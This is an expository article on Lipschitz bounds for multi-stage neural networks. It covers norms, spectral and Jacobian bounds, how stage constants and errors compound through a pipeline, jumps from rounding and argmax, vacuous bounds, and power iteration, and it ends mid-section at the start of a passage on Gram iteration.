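# Lipschitz bounds on end-to-end deviation in multi-stage neural networks

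## Lipschitz constants, norms and stages

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. If a function has the bound 5, two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.5 apart, wherever the inputs are. Researchers compute such bounds for neural networks because a change to the input that no person would notice can greatly alter the output.

Many systems chain several networks together. A robot controller may begin with an image encoder, which turns the pixels of a camera image into a shorter list of numbers. A reasoning module works on that list, and an output head turns the result into a motor command. Each of these parts is a stage: it takes the previous part's output as its input. A stage can be a whole network or a single layer. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, write a family of robot models in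 this form:

$$a = f_a(f_r(f_v(o), \ell))$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $\ell$ the written instruction, $f_v$ the encoder, $f_r$ the reasoning module, $f_a$ the output head, and $a$ a command of seven numbers. If the instruction is fixed, the pipeline is a composition of three functions.

If noise alters the image slightly, or an error enters the list of numbers between the encoder and the reasoning module, the robot issues a different command. The distance between the two commands is the end-to-end deviation. For a change of size at most $\delta$, a bound of the form $L\delta$ limits this deviation over all images and all directions of change. Its usefulness depends on the range of the output. If each of the seven numbers in the command lies between −1 and 1, no two commands can be more than $2\sqrt{7} \approx 5.3$ apart. With $L = 1{,}000$, a change of size 0.001 can move the command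 by at most 1. For a change of size 0.01, the bound is 10, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible deviation.

### Norms and linear stages

A norm gives every vector a length, subject to three conditions: the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, multiplying a vector by a number $c$ multiplies its length by $|c|$, and only the zero vector has length zero. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. The most familiar norm is the Euclidean norm, which gives the vector (3, 4) the length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

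Once the norms are fixed, the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ on a region $\Omega$ is

$$L(f, \Omega) = \sup_{x \neq y \in \Omega} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

Here, sup is the least upper bound of the ratio, a value that the ratio reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a paper on estimating the Lipschitz constant, describes the constant as the worst-case output deviation per unit of input change.

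Linear stages are the easy case. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, with a weight matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$. When two outputs are subtracted, $b$ cancels and $W(x - y)$ remains, so the constant is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. In Euclidean length this factor is the spectral norm of $W$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the singular values of $A$, and the larger one is the spectral norm. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$, which are 45 and 5, so they are about 6.71 and 2.24. The matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), a stretch of 6.71, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of 2.24. Two inputs that differ along the first direction therefore end up three times as far apart as two that differ equally along the second.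 The eigenvalues of $A$ itself are 3 and 5, and neither is the Lipschitz constant. The larger of them, the spectral radius, matters when a stage applies the same matrix many times. The rule also covers convolutional layers, as the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains, because a convolution is a linear map with a large and very regular matrix. For matrices of that size, power iteration approximates the largest singular value without computing the rest.

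### Jacobians and nonlinear stages

Most stages are not linear, but near a typical point they behave almost as if they were. The matrix that describes this behaviour is the Jacobian, whose entries are the first derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2, x_2)$ has the Jacobian

$$J(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2x_1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with spectral norm $2|x_1|$ or 1, whichever is larger. At the point (0.9, 0) a tiny change can grow by a factor of 1.8, and at the origin it cannot grow at all.

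On an open convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) give a short proof for functions with one output in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, and the same idea works for several outputs. The constant is at most the supremum because the straight segment between any two points $x$ and $y$ stays inside a convex region, and each small step along it changes the output by at most the step's length times the supremum. Adding up the steps bounds the total change by the supremum times the distance from $x$ to $y$. The constant is also at least the supremum, because at a point where the Jacobian's norm is near the supremum, a very short step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by nearly the supremum times the step's length.

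The first half fails if the segment leaves the region. For example, a function that equals 0 on one disc and 10 on a separate disc has a zero Jacobian everywhere on both, yet its outputs differ by 10 between them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state the equality for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment and so also needs convexity. Their algorithm works on convex regions, so their computations are unaffected.

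A second complication is that common networks have kinks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number by zero and has no derivative at zero. Jordan and Dimakis handle this with a generalised Jacobian, which at a kink includes the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points, and the equality still holds. A network built only from linear layers and piecewise linear functions such as ReLU splits its input space into polyhedra and is linear on each, so its constant is the largest matrix norm among the pieces. Splittgerber (2026) uses this result in *ExLipBaB* to compute exact constants. If a ReLU follows the matrix $A$ above, there are four pieces. The norm is 6.71 with both units active, 6.40 with only the second active, 3 with only the first, and 0 with neither, so the constant over the whole plane is 6.71.

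Software can compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this function at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this error, so in practice it affects constructed examples more than trained networks.

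### The constant, the bound and the measurement

The term "Lipschitz constant" is used loosely for three different numbers. The first is the true constant, the supremum defined above. The second is a Lipschitz bound, which is any number proved to be at least as large as the true constant; *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) calls the constant the smallest Lipschitz bound. The third is the observed sensitivity, the largest ratio of output change to input change found by changing some inputs and measuring the results. It cannot exceed the true constant, and it may be lower because the worst pair of inputs may not have been tested. Jacobian norms at sampled points serve the same purpose, because each is the limit of such ratios for very small changes.

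People work with bounds and measurements because the true constant is usually too hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P equals NP. For three-layer networks, even approximating the constant within a guaranteed factor is NP-hard, no matter how large the factor, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). An upper bound that may be far too high can still be computed quickly.

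Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, show all this on a network small enough to examine thoroughly. It has two inputs and sorts points in a square with sides of length 10 into three classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over one million points spread across the square. The second figure is still a measurement, though probably close to the true Lipschitz constant for the square. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gave an upper bound of 389.1, so the true constant lies between 144.2 and 389.1. The tightness ratio is the bound divided by the observed sensitivity. It is 2.7 for the dense search; a ratio of 1 would mean that the tested inputs reach the bound.

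The true constant in that experiment is unknown, so the ratio cannot show how much of the gap comes from the bound and how much from the measurement. Jordan and Dimakis computed the constant exactly for small networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens, on small regions around input images. On average, the largest value from random test points was 42% below the constant, and the simplest bound was 213% above it. The tightness ratio there would be roughly 5.4, because the bound is about 3.1 times too high and the measurement about 1.7 times too low. They also tested CLEVER, a statistical estimator that extrapolates from samples, which was 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data. Such an estimate is neither a bound nor a measurement in the sense above, and it cannot safely replace either.

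### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds over the entire input space, while a local constant holds only over a stated region. A function can have local constants but no global one. For example, the function $(x_1^2, x_2)$ has the local constant 2 on the strip where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, and 6 where it lies between −3 and 3, but it has no global constant because its slope grows without limit.

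Self-attention, the operation transformer networks use to combine information from different positions in a sequence, also has no finite Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Luo and colleagues collect several bounds that are finite on any ball of inputs and grow with the ball's radius. If the encoder or the reasoning module of the robot pipeline contains standard self-attention, that stage has no global Lipschitz constant, and any finite bound must specify the region of inputs where it holds.

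Splittgerber warns that the term "local Lipschitz constant", a number for one region, clashes with the mathematical term "locally Lipschitz continuous", which describes a property of a function. A function has this property if every point has some neighbourhood with a finite Lipschitz constant. The squaring function and self-attention are both locally Lipschitz continuous.

A smaller region usually gives a smaller constant, but the guarantee no longer applies if either of the two inputs falls outside it. This restriction affects every stage of the robot pipeline. For example, a local constant for the reasoning module helps only if its region contains every vector the encoder can send. Khromov and Singh propose an "effective" constant, restricted to the neighbourhood of realistic data. This is close to what a user cares about, but it is hard to use in proofs because nobody can write down the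 boundary of realistic data.

### Why the norms must be stated

The Euclidean norm is one of many norms. The maximum norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries. The root-mean-square norm is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so it measures the typical size of an entry. The vector (3, 4) has length 4 in the maximum norm, 5 in the Euclidean norm and about 3.54 in the root-mean-square norm.

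The differences between these norms are mild for vectors with two entries but can be much larger for images. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel greyscale image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in both the maximum norm and the root-mean-square norm, but 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, because $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Changing a single pixel by 1 has size 1 in the maximum and Euclidean norms, but about 0.036 in the root-mean-square norm. The second change is therefore ten times as large as the first in the maximum norm, but only about a third as large in the other two.

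The constant depends on the norms used for inputs and outputs. The matrix $A$ has the constant 6.71 with Euclidean norms on both sides and 9 with maximum norms on both sides. With the maximum norm for inputs and the Euclidean norm for outputs, the constant is 9.49. With the Euclidean norm for inputs and the maximum norm for outputs, it is 6.40. All four values are equally correct, so a constant is meaningful only when both norms are specified.

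Multiplying a Lipschitz constant from one source by a perturbation size from another can give a wrong bound if the two use different norms. Tests of image models often let every colour value change by up to 8/255, about 0.031, which is a limit in the maximum norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so this limit allows a Euclidean change of up to 12.2. A bound made from spectral norms should be multiplied by 12.2, because spectral norms measure changes in the Euclidean norm. Jordan and Dimakis had to include a similar conversion factor, the square root of the dimension, to make their simplest bound valid in the norms they used, and this factor may account for part of the bound's 213% excess.

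Newhouse and colleagues state their bounds for transformers in root-mean-square norms for both inputs and outputs. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the constant in those norms is the spectral norm times $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$. This factor is 1 for square matrices, but about 147 for a pipeline that maps 150,528 image entries to seven motor values. The same model could therefore be reported with a constant of 1 in a paper that uses Euclidean norms and about 147 in one that uses root-mean-square norms.

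### The first layer-by-layer bound

Scaman and Virmaux trace the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). That paper is best known for adversarial examples, inputs with barely visible changes that make a network misclassify them. To see where the instability could come from, Szegedy and colleagues took an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, wrote it as a composition of layers, and computed the operator norm, here the spectral norm, of each linear part.

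| Layer | Weights | Upper bound on the layer's constant |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9216 × 4096 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4096 × 4096 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4096 × 1000 | 4 |

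The ReLU after each linear part does not raise these numbers, because it never moves two values further apart. The same is true of max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Every entry exceeds 1, so the linear part of every layer, including the first, can enlarge some change to its input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, which Szegedy and colleagues called a "conservative" measure. They noted that sufficiently small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that such examples exist.

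The same paper uses two different norms. Its experiments on handwritten digits report the size of adversarial changes as a root-mean-square over 784 pixels, and for one small network the average change needed was 0.058. Its layer bounds, which are for the ImageNet network, use Euclidean length. Converting the digit figure to Euclidean length multiplies it by √784 = 28, giving about 1.6. Multiplying a Euclidean bound for the digit network by 0.058 instead would therefore understate the permitted deviation by a factor of 28.

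## Combining stage constants into an end-to-end bound

The definition of the Lipschitz constant justifies multiplying stage constants in two lines. Let a stage $f$ with constant $L_f$ feed a stage $g$ with constant $L_g$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\begin{aligned}\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| &\le L_g\,\|f(x) - f(y)\| \\ &\le L_g L_f\,\|x - y\|\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the definition to $g$ with inputs $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, and the second applies it to $f$. Repeating this for a chain of $K$ stages gives the product bound $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$.

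A pipeline of three stages with constants 2, 5 and 0.5 has an end-to-end bound of 5, the product of the three, so an input deviation of 0.01 can become at most 0.05 at the output. The deviation can reach 0.02 after the first stage and 0.10 after the second, before the third stage at least halves it. The product can be large in a long chain even when each constant is moderate. For example, the eight layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for their ImageNet network multiply to about 790,000, although none of them exceeds 11.

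### Sums, branches and residual connections

Many networks contain parallel branches. If branches $f$ and $g$ read the same input and have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$, the triangle inequality bounds the constant of their sum by $L_f + L_g$, and that of a weighted sum $af + bg$ by $|a|L_f + |b|L_g$. If the network concatenates the outputs, the bound is $\sqrt{L_f^2 + L_g^2}$ in the Euclidean norm and the larger of the two constants in the maximum norm. For example, branches with constants 3 and 4 give a bound of 7 when added. When concatenated, they give 5 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the maximum norm.

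A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$. The copied input has constant 1, so the sum rule gives $1 + L$ for a block with constant $L$. Twenty-four such blocks in sequence, each with $L = 1$, have the bound $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. A change can pass through or around each block, so there are $2^{24}$ routes from input to output, and each contributes 1 to the bound.

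That bound is correct and sometimes exact. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, a block that copies its input doubles the signal at every layer. A block that outputs $-x$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, but $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$ is always zero. The sum rule uses only the constants, so it gives 2 in both cases.

For their transformers, Newhouse and colleagues adopt a weighted form from earlier work by Large and colleagues, with $N$ the number of layers:

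$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

The sum rule now gives $1 + (L-1)/N$ per layer, which equals 1 at any depth when $L = 1$. If every block has a constant of 2, the bound over 24 layers is about 2.7, compared with $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, for ordinary residual connections. However, the weighted form keeps the bound small only if the block constants are small. With a constant of 50 per block, it still gives about $4 \times 10^{11}$.

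### Stages with errors of their own

Engineers often replace a stage with a version that uses less memory or computation. They quantise it (store its weights in fewer bits), distil it (train a smaller network to imitate it) or approximate a slow calculation with a fast one. The final output then deviates because each replaced stage adds its own error, and the input may also have changed.

Let $f_k$ be the original stage and $\tilde f_k$ its replacement, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest distance between their outputs when both receive the same input. Write $z_k$ and $\tilde z_k$ for the values after stage $k$ in the original and the replaced pipeline, and $e_k$ for the distance between them. Adding and subtracting $f_k(\tilde z_{k-1})$ splits this distance into two parts:

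$$e_k \le \|\tilde f_k(\tilde z_{k-1}) - f_k(\tilde z_{k-1})\| + \|f_k(\tilde z_{k-1}) - f_k(z_{k-1})\| \le \varepsilon_k + L_k e_{k-1}$$

The first part compares two stages on one input, and the second compares one stage on two inputs. Substituting the inequality into itself, stage after stage, gives

$$e_K \le e_0 \prod_{j=1}^{K} L_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{K} L_j$$

The end-to-end bound multiplies each stage's error by the Lipschitz constants of all later stages, but not by the stage's own constant. No stages follow the last one, so its product is empty and equals 1, which leaves its error unchanged.

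Suppose the three stages with constants 2, 5 and 0.5 have errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and the input deviation is still 0.01. The deviation is at most $0.02 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ after the first stage and $0.01 + 5 \times 0.04 = 0.21$ after the second. The output deviation is at most $0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.135$, compared with a bound of 0.05 without stage errors.

| Source of deviation | Size | Multiplier | Contribution at the output |
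|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.01 | 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.050 |
| Stage 1 error | 0.02 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.050 |
| Stage 2 error | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Stage 3 error | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

An engineer who can make only one stage more accurate should choose the first. Removing its error lowers the bound by 0.05, while removing the third stage's error, the largest of the three, lowers it by 0.03. Halving one stage's constant instead would lower the bound to 0.11 for the first stage, 0.085 for the second and 0.0825 for the third. The third constant has the largest effect here, even though it is already the smallest, because it multiplies all the deviation that reaches the third stage.

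*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) derives this sum for chains that mix fitted networks with exact operations such as logical rules. An exact stage has $\varepsilon_k = 0$, so the paper concludes that a chain made entirely of exact stages accumulates no error. That is true if the input is also exact. In a mixed chain, however, an exact stage can still amplify error from earlier stages. Making the second stage in the calculation above exact removes only 0.005 from the bound, and its constant of 5 still multiplies the incoming error.

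Rocha and colleagues also warn that an error of 0.0001 may be invisible after one step but not after twenty. How much the error can grow depends on the stage constants. If every stage has error $\varepsilon$ and constant $L$, the bound after $T$ stages is $T\varepsilon$ for $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon(L^T - 1)/(L - 1)$ otherwise. Twenty errors of 0.0001 therefore add up to at most 0.002 with $L = 1$, but about 0.66 with $L = 1.5$. With $L = 0.5$, the total stays below 0.0002 for any number of stages.

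*Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (Fernando, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves these three cases for a system that answers questions about instructional videos. The system chains small networks, each trained to represent one relation, such as the relation from a step in a task to the tool it requires. The proof compares each network with an ideal version of its relation and obtains the bound $L_k e_{k-1} + 3\varepsilon_k$. It adds and subtracts the ideal relation's output on the actual input, but only the trained network has a known Lipschitz constant, so switching back to that network adds another $2\varepsilon_k$. Adding and subtracting $\tilde f_k(z_{k-1})$, the trained network's output on the ideal input, reduces the $3\varepsilon_k$ to $\varepsilon_k$. In general, the bound can use the Lipschitz constant of either the original stage or its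 replacement, provided that $\varepsilon_k$ covers the inputs at which the proof compares the two stages.

The figure of 0.135 is for comparing the original pipeline on one input with the replaced pipeline on another. For two runs of the replaced pipeline, the product rule applies directly if the replaced stages' constants are known. If only the original constants are known, each stage can add as much as $2\varepsilon_k$, because both runs may be off by $\varepsilon_k$ in opposite directions.

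### What the constants must cover

The product rule is valid only if each stage's output is measured in the same norm as the next stage's input. Suppose three stages have constants 2, 5 and 0.5, where the first constant limits the largest change in any of 400 output values, but the second applies to the Euclidean length of the input change. A change of 1 in each of 400 values has Euclidean length 20, so the correct end-to-end bound is $2 \times 20 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 100$. Omitting the conversion factor of 20 gives 5, which may be too small.

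The region where a stage's local constant holds must also contain that stage's inputs from both runs being compared. Suppose the constant 5 holds only for vectors of length at most 1, and the first stage's output in the original run has length 0.97. If the other run's output deviates from this by up to 0.04, its length could reach 1.01, and the constant would no longer apply.

Newhouse and colleagues use a version of self-attention that has Lipschitz constant 1 for inputs of norm 1 and, like the standard version, larger constants for larger inputs. They therefore first compute, layer by layer, how large the vectors inside the transformer can become, then use those limits to bound each attention block. They also replace or remove components that would interfere with the second step. For example, they divide the GELU activation function by its maximum slope, 1.1289, so that it has Lipschitz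 constant 1.

The product must include a constant for every operation between the named stages. Image models commonly subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 has the constant 4, which would raise the example's bound from 5 to 20. Rescaling a vector to length 1 is riskier because its constant is $1/r$ on vectors of length at least $r$, and no finite constant holds near zero. Fernando and colleagues assume that every vector passed between their networks has length 1. If a rescaling step enforces this, the product must also include that step's constant.

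Direct connections that skip a stage are also easy to miss. *FLOWFORGE* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the next state of a fluid on a grid, filling in the grid in stages. Each stage can read values written by all the earlier ones. The paper's stability result bounds the effect of a change at stage $r$ on stage $s$ by the product of the constants from $r+1$ to $s$. This bound would hold if each stage read only its immediate predecessor, but the direct connections make it false. Suppose the second and third stages both have the constant 0.5, and the first stage's output changes by 1. The second stage's output can then change by 0.5. The third stage reads both values, whose combined change has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$, so its own output can change by 0.56, more than the 0.25 given by the product.

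Applying the recursion to everything a stage reads, instead of only to the last value written, corrects the bound. If all the constants are 1, the bound on the change then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ with each stage after the second, whereas the product of the constants stays at 1. The bound can still grow when the constants are below 1.

### Rounding, token choice and other jumps

Some common operations have no finite Lipschitz constant. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, sends 0.4999 to 0 and 0.5001 to 1, so a change of 0.0002 becomes 5,000 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

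The jump itself is limited, however, and an additive term can take its place in the recursion:

$$e_k \le L_k e_{k-1} + \xi_k$$

Rounding to multiples of $q$ moves a number by at most $q/2$, so two rounded numbers differ by at most $q$ more than the originals. Rounding therefore satisfies the inequality with $L_k = 1$ and $\xi_k = q$. For a vector of $n$ rounded numbers, $\xi_k = q\sqrt{n}$ in the Euclidean norm. If the example pipeline has no stage errors and its second stage's output is a single number, rounded to a multiple of 0.1 before the third stage, then the third stage halves the extra 0.1 and the final bound rises from 0.05 to 0.10. As the input deviation shrinks to zero, this bound shrinks only to 0.05, because very small input changes are no longer guaranteed to have very small effects when the pipeline contains a jump.

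Argmax, which picks the position of the largest number in a list, causes bigger jumps. A language model that always chooses its highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word) uses argmax at every step. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the next stage then receives a different token's vector. The only general limit on this jump is $D$, the largest distance between any two token vectors. The recursion therefore uses $L_k = 0$ and $\xi_k = D$, so the bound after this stage doesn't depend on the incoming deviation, but the full $D$ enters the later stages.

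A better bound is possible when the top score has a clear lead. If the vector of scores moves by at most $\delta$ in Euclidean length, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$. In the example, the second stage's output moves by at most 0.10 without stage errors. If those outputs are token scores and the leading token is ahead by more than 0.141, the chosen token cannot change, so the later stages receive identical inputs. This local guarantee requires checking the lead on each input, and it no longer holds once one token in a sequence changes.

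Trinh and colleagues use an additive bound of this kind for a robot model that picks each action from 2,048 bins. Their additive term is the largest change in any component of the command when a token moves by one bin. That term is large enough only if the token moves to a neighbouring bin. An argmax over all the bins can jump across many of them, for instance when two distant actions have nearly equal scores, and the additive term must then cover the longer jump.

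The most general version of the recursion comes from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, who study AI agents that search for biomedical papers and write literature reviews. Their recursion includes the replacement error $\varepsilon_k$ and the jump term $\xi_k$ together:

$$e_k \le \varepsilon_k + \xi_k + L_k e_{k-1}$$

The jump term covers cut-offs such as keeping only the ten best papers, shortening a text that is too long, or rerouting a task when a score crosses a threshold. The agents also behave randomly, so Han and colleagues measure distances between distributions of outputs. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between outcomes after pairing the two distributions as closely as possible. Random token choice can have a finite Lipschitz constant under this distance because a small change in the scores changes the probabilities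 only slightly, although two individual runs may still end far apart.

### Vacuous bounds

If two outputs can differ by at most $D$, a Lipschitz bound $L$ is vacuous for input deviations above $D/L$, because the resulting limit on output deviation is then larger than $D$. If the example pipeline outputs a number between 0 and 1, its bound of 5 is vacuous for input deviations above 0.2. Including the three stage errors lowers this threshold to 0.183. For 24 residual blocks whose residual branches each have constant 1, with the same output range, the threshold is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

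For the ImageNet network of Szegedy and colleagues, the end-to-end bound is too loose to limit the output probabilities, even for the smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value by one of its 255 steps changes the input by about 0.004. Multiplying this by the product of the stage constants, 790,000, gives a bound of about 3,100 on the change in class scores. Converting the scores to probabilities cannot increase the distance between them, so the same bound holds for the probabilities, but two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

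In a far more extreme case, Newhouse and colleagues could match the accuracy of an ordinary transformer with 145 million parameters only by relaxing their limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, and the bound would allow a change of that size to grow to $10^{219}$. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no value inside the same model exceeded 160. A bound this large is still valid, but it adds nothing to what the range of the output already guarantees.

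Known ranges can also tighten the bound in the middle of a pipeline. If any two outputs of stage $k$ are at most $D_k$ apart, then $e_k$ is at most the smaller of $D_k$ and the value from the recursion. In the example, with an input deviation of 1 and no stage errors, the recursion gives bounds of 10 after the second stage and 5 at the output. If the second stage's output is a number between 0 and 1, its deviation is at most 1, and the final bound falls to 0.5.

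### Assumed and computed constants in recent pipeline theorems

Several 2026 papers use this recursion to prove end-to-end theorems. Finding the constants is the hardest part, and most of these papers assume them instead. Rocha and colleagues use the constants as symbols in a general argument about why errors compound. Zhang and colleagues assume that a constant exists for each stage of their fluid model. Their predictor has four layers and about 60,000 parameters, so computing a bound from the spectral norms of its layers would take little compute. The bound would show whether the constants are below 1, as they must be for their argument that errors shrink from stage to stage.

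*WaSP* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data for networks that learn mappings between functions, proves a worst-case bound in which the same two constants recur at every step. If their product is $r$, an error made $m$ steps before the end is multiplied by $r^m$ in the final bound. For an error made twenty steps before the end, this factor is about 0.12 if $r = 0.9$ and 6.7 if $r = 1.1$. The theorem covers both cases, so the bound's practical meaning depends on the values of the two constants, which the theorem does not specify.

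*The Finite Primitive Basis Theorem for Computational Imaging* (2026) calculates constants for particular operations. It treats an imaging system, such as a CT scanner, as a chain of mathematical operations and limits the size of the signal at each stage. One operation is an exponential, which, like squaring, has only local constants. For typical CT signals, the paper bounds its constant by $5e^5$, or about 742. This bound depends heavily on the signal range, since the function $e^{5x}$ has a constant of about 742 for $x$ between −1 and 1, but about 2,017 if an earlier stage can deliver values up to 1.2.

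According to the same paper, one or two operations of this kind usually dominate the product, while most of the others have constants of 1. The exponential is an exact formula, so it adds no error of its own, but it can still amplify errors from earlier stages by a factor of up to 742. According to the paper, the norm of the whole imaging model grows in proportion, which keeps the relative error under control, but a user who needs a limit in absolute units must still include the factor.

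Han and colleagues measured a constant, instead of calculating one, by running whole literature-review pipelines twice on the same tasks with different inputs. Their estimate of 0.890 is an observed sensitivity, so the true constant may be higher. They used the estimate to decide whether a pipeline that had received the target review's reference list could be compared fairly with five others that had to search for papers themselves. The difference in inputs was 0.94 to 0.98. Multiplied by 0.890 and by the constants of the scoring rules, typically 0.83, it could account for a score difference of 0.70 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This exceeded their tolerance, typically 0.21, so they refused all five comparisons.

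Those refusals hold even if the constant was underestimated, because a higher value would only have widened the permitted difference. An underestimate would matter if Han and colleagues had accepted a comparison based on the estimate, but they accepted only comparisons whose inputs matched exactly, which did not depend on the constant. Their test of the multi-stage theorem was weaker. Evaluators can read a published pipeline's intermediate results from its logs but cannot replace them, so Han and colleagues could check the multi-stage bound only on synthetic chains.

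*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) bounds the change in a model's final loss using a separate amplification factor for each step's error, plus a remainder that grows with the square of the accumulated deviations. A factor that describes only very small changes needs such a remainder, as the function $x^2$ shows. Its slope at $x = 1$ is 2, so if $x$ increases by 0.1, a linear estimate of the increase in output is 0.2. The actual increase is 0.21, and the missing 0.01 is the square of 0.1. A constant valid for all $x$ between 0 and 3 would be 6, which permits a change of 0.6 and needs no remainder. The bound with local factors is much tighter for small errors, but its remainder can exceed the main term when errors are large.

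## Estimating the constant of a single stage

An end-to-end bound is valid only if every constant in the product is at least as large as the true constant of its stage. If eight stages each have an estimate that is 5% too low, the product is about a third too low. An estimate that is too high only makes the bound looser.

Most neural stages are built from linear layers, convolutions, activation functions, normalisation layers and attention. Some of their constants follow from a formula, while others need an algorithm or hold only for a limited range of inputs.

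### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of a linear layer's weight matrix $W$ gives its spectral norm directly, but the cost for a square matrix grows with the cube of its width. Power iteration is cheaper because it needs only products of $W$ and its transpose with single vectors:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $Wv$. Its length is the current estimate. Divide $Wv$ by its length to get $u$.
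3. Compute $W^\top u$ and divide it by its length to get a new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The earlier matrix $A$, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has spectral norm $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7082$. If the run starts from $v = (1, 0)$, then $Av = (3, 4)$ and the first estimate is 5. Dividing by 5 gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $A^\top u = (5, 4)$, which rescales to $v \approx (0.781, 0.625)$. The matrix stretches this vector by a factor of 6.6717, which is the second estimate. The next two rounds give 6.7077 and 6.7082.

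Each round multiplies $v$ by $A^\top A$ and rescales it. The multiplication scales the part of $v$ along (1, 1), the direction that $A$ stretches most, by 45 and the part along (1, −1) by only 5, so $v$ turns towards (1, 1). In the later rounds the error shrinks by a factor of about $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^4$ per round, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest and second-largest singular values. This factor is 81 for $A$ but only 1.04 if $\sigma_2$ is 99% of $\sigma_1$.

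Each power iteration estimate is the factor by which $W$ stretches a particular vector. The spectral norm is the largest such factor, so the estimates approach it from below, and an unfinished run gives a measurement instead of an upper bound. An estimate that has almost stopped changing may also be far from the spectral norm. When the run starts from a multiple of (1, −0.999), which is almost exactly the direction that $A$ stretches least, the first two estimates are 2.23607 and 2.23625. They differ by less than 0.01%, so many stopping rules would end the run there, at a third of the true value. The next estimates are 2.25, 3.11, 6.45 and 6.70. A random start is rarely this close to the least-stretched direction, but a certificate cannot rely on avoiding it.

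### Gram iteration

The simplest upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it cannot be smaller than the largest of them. For $A$ it is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, only 5% too high, but for a rotation of 1,000-dimensional space, whose singular values are all 1, it is 31.6.

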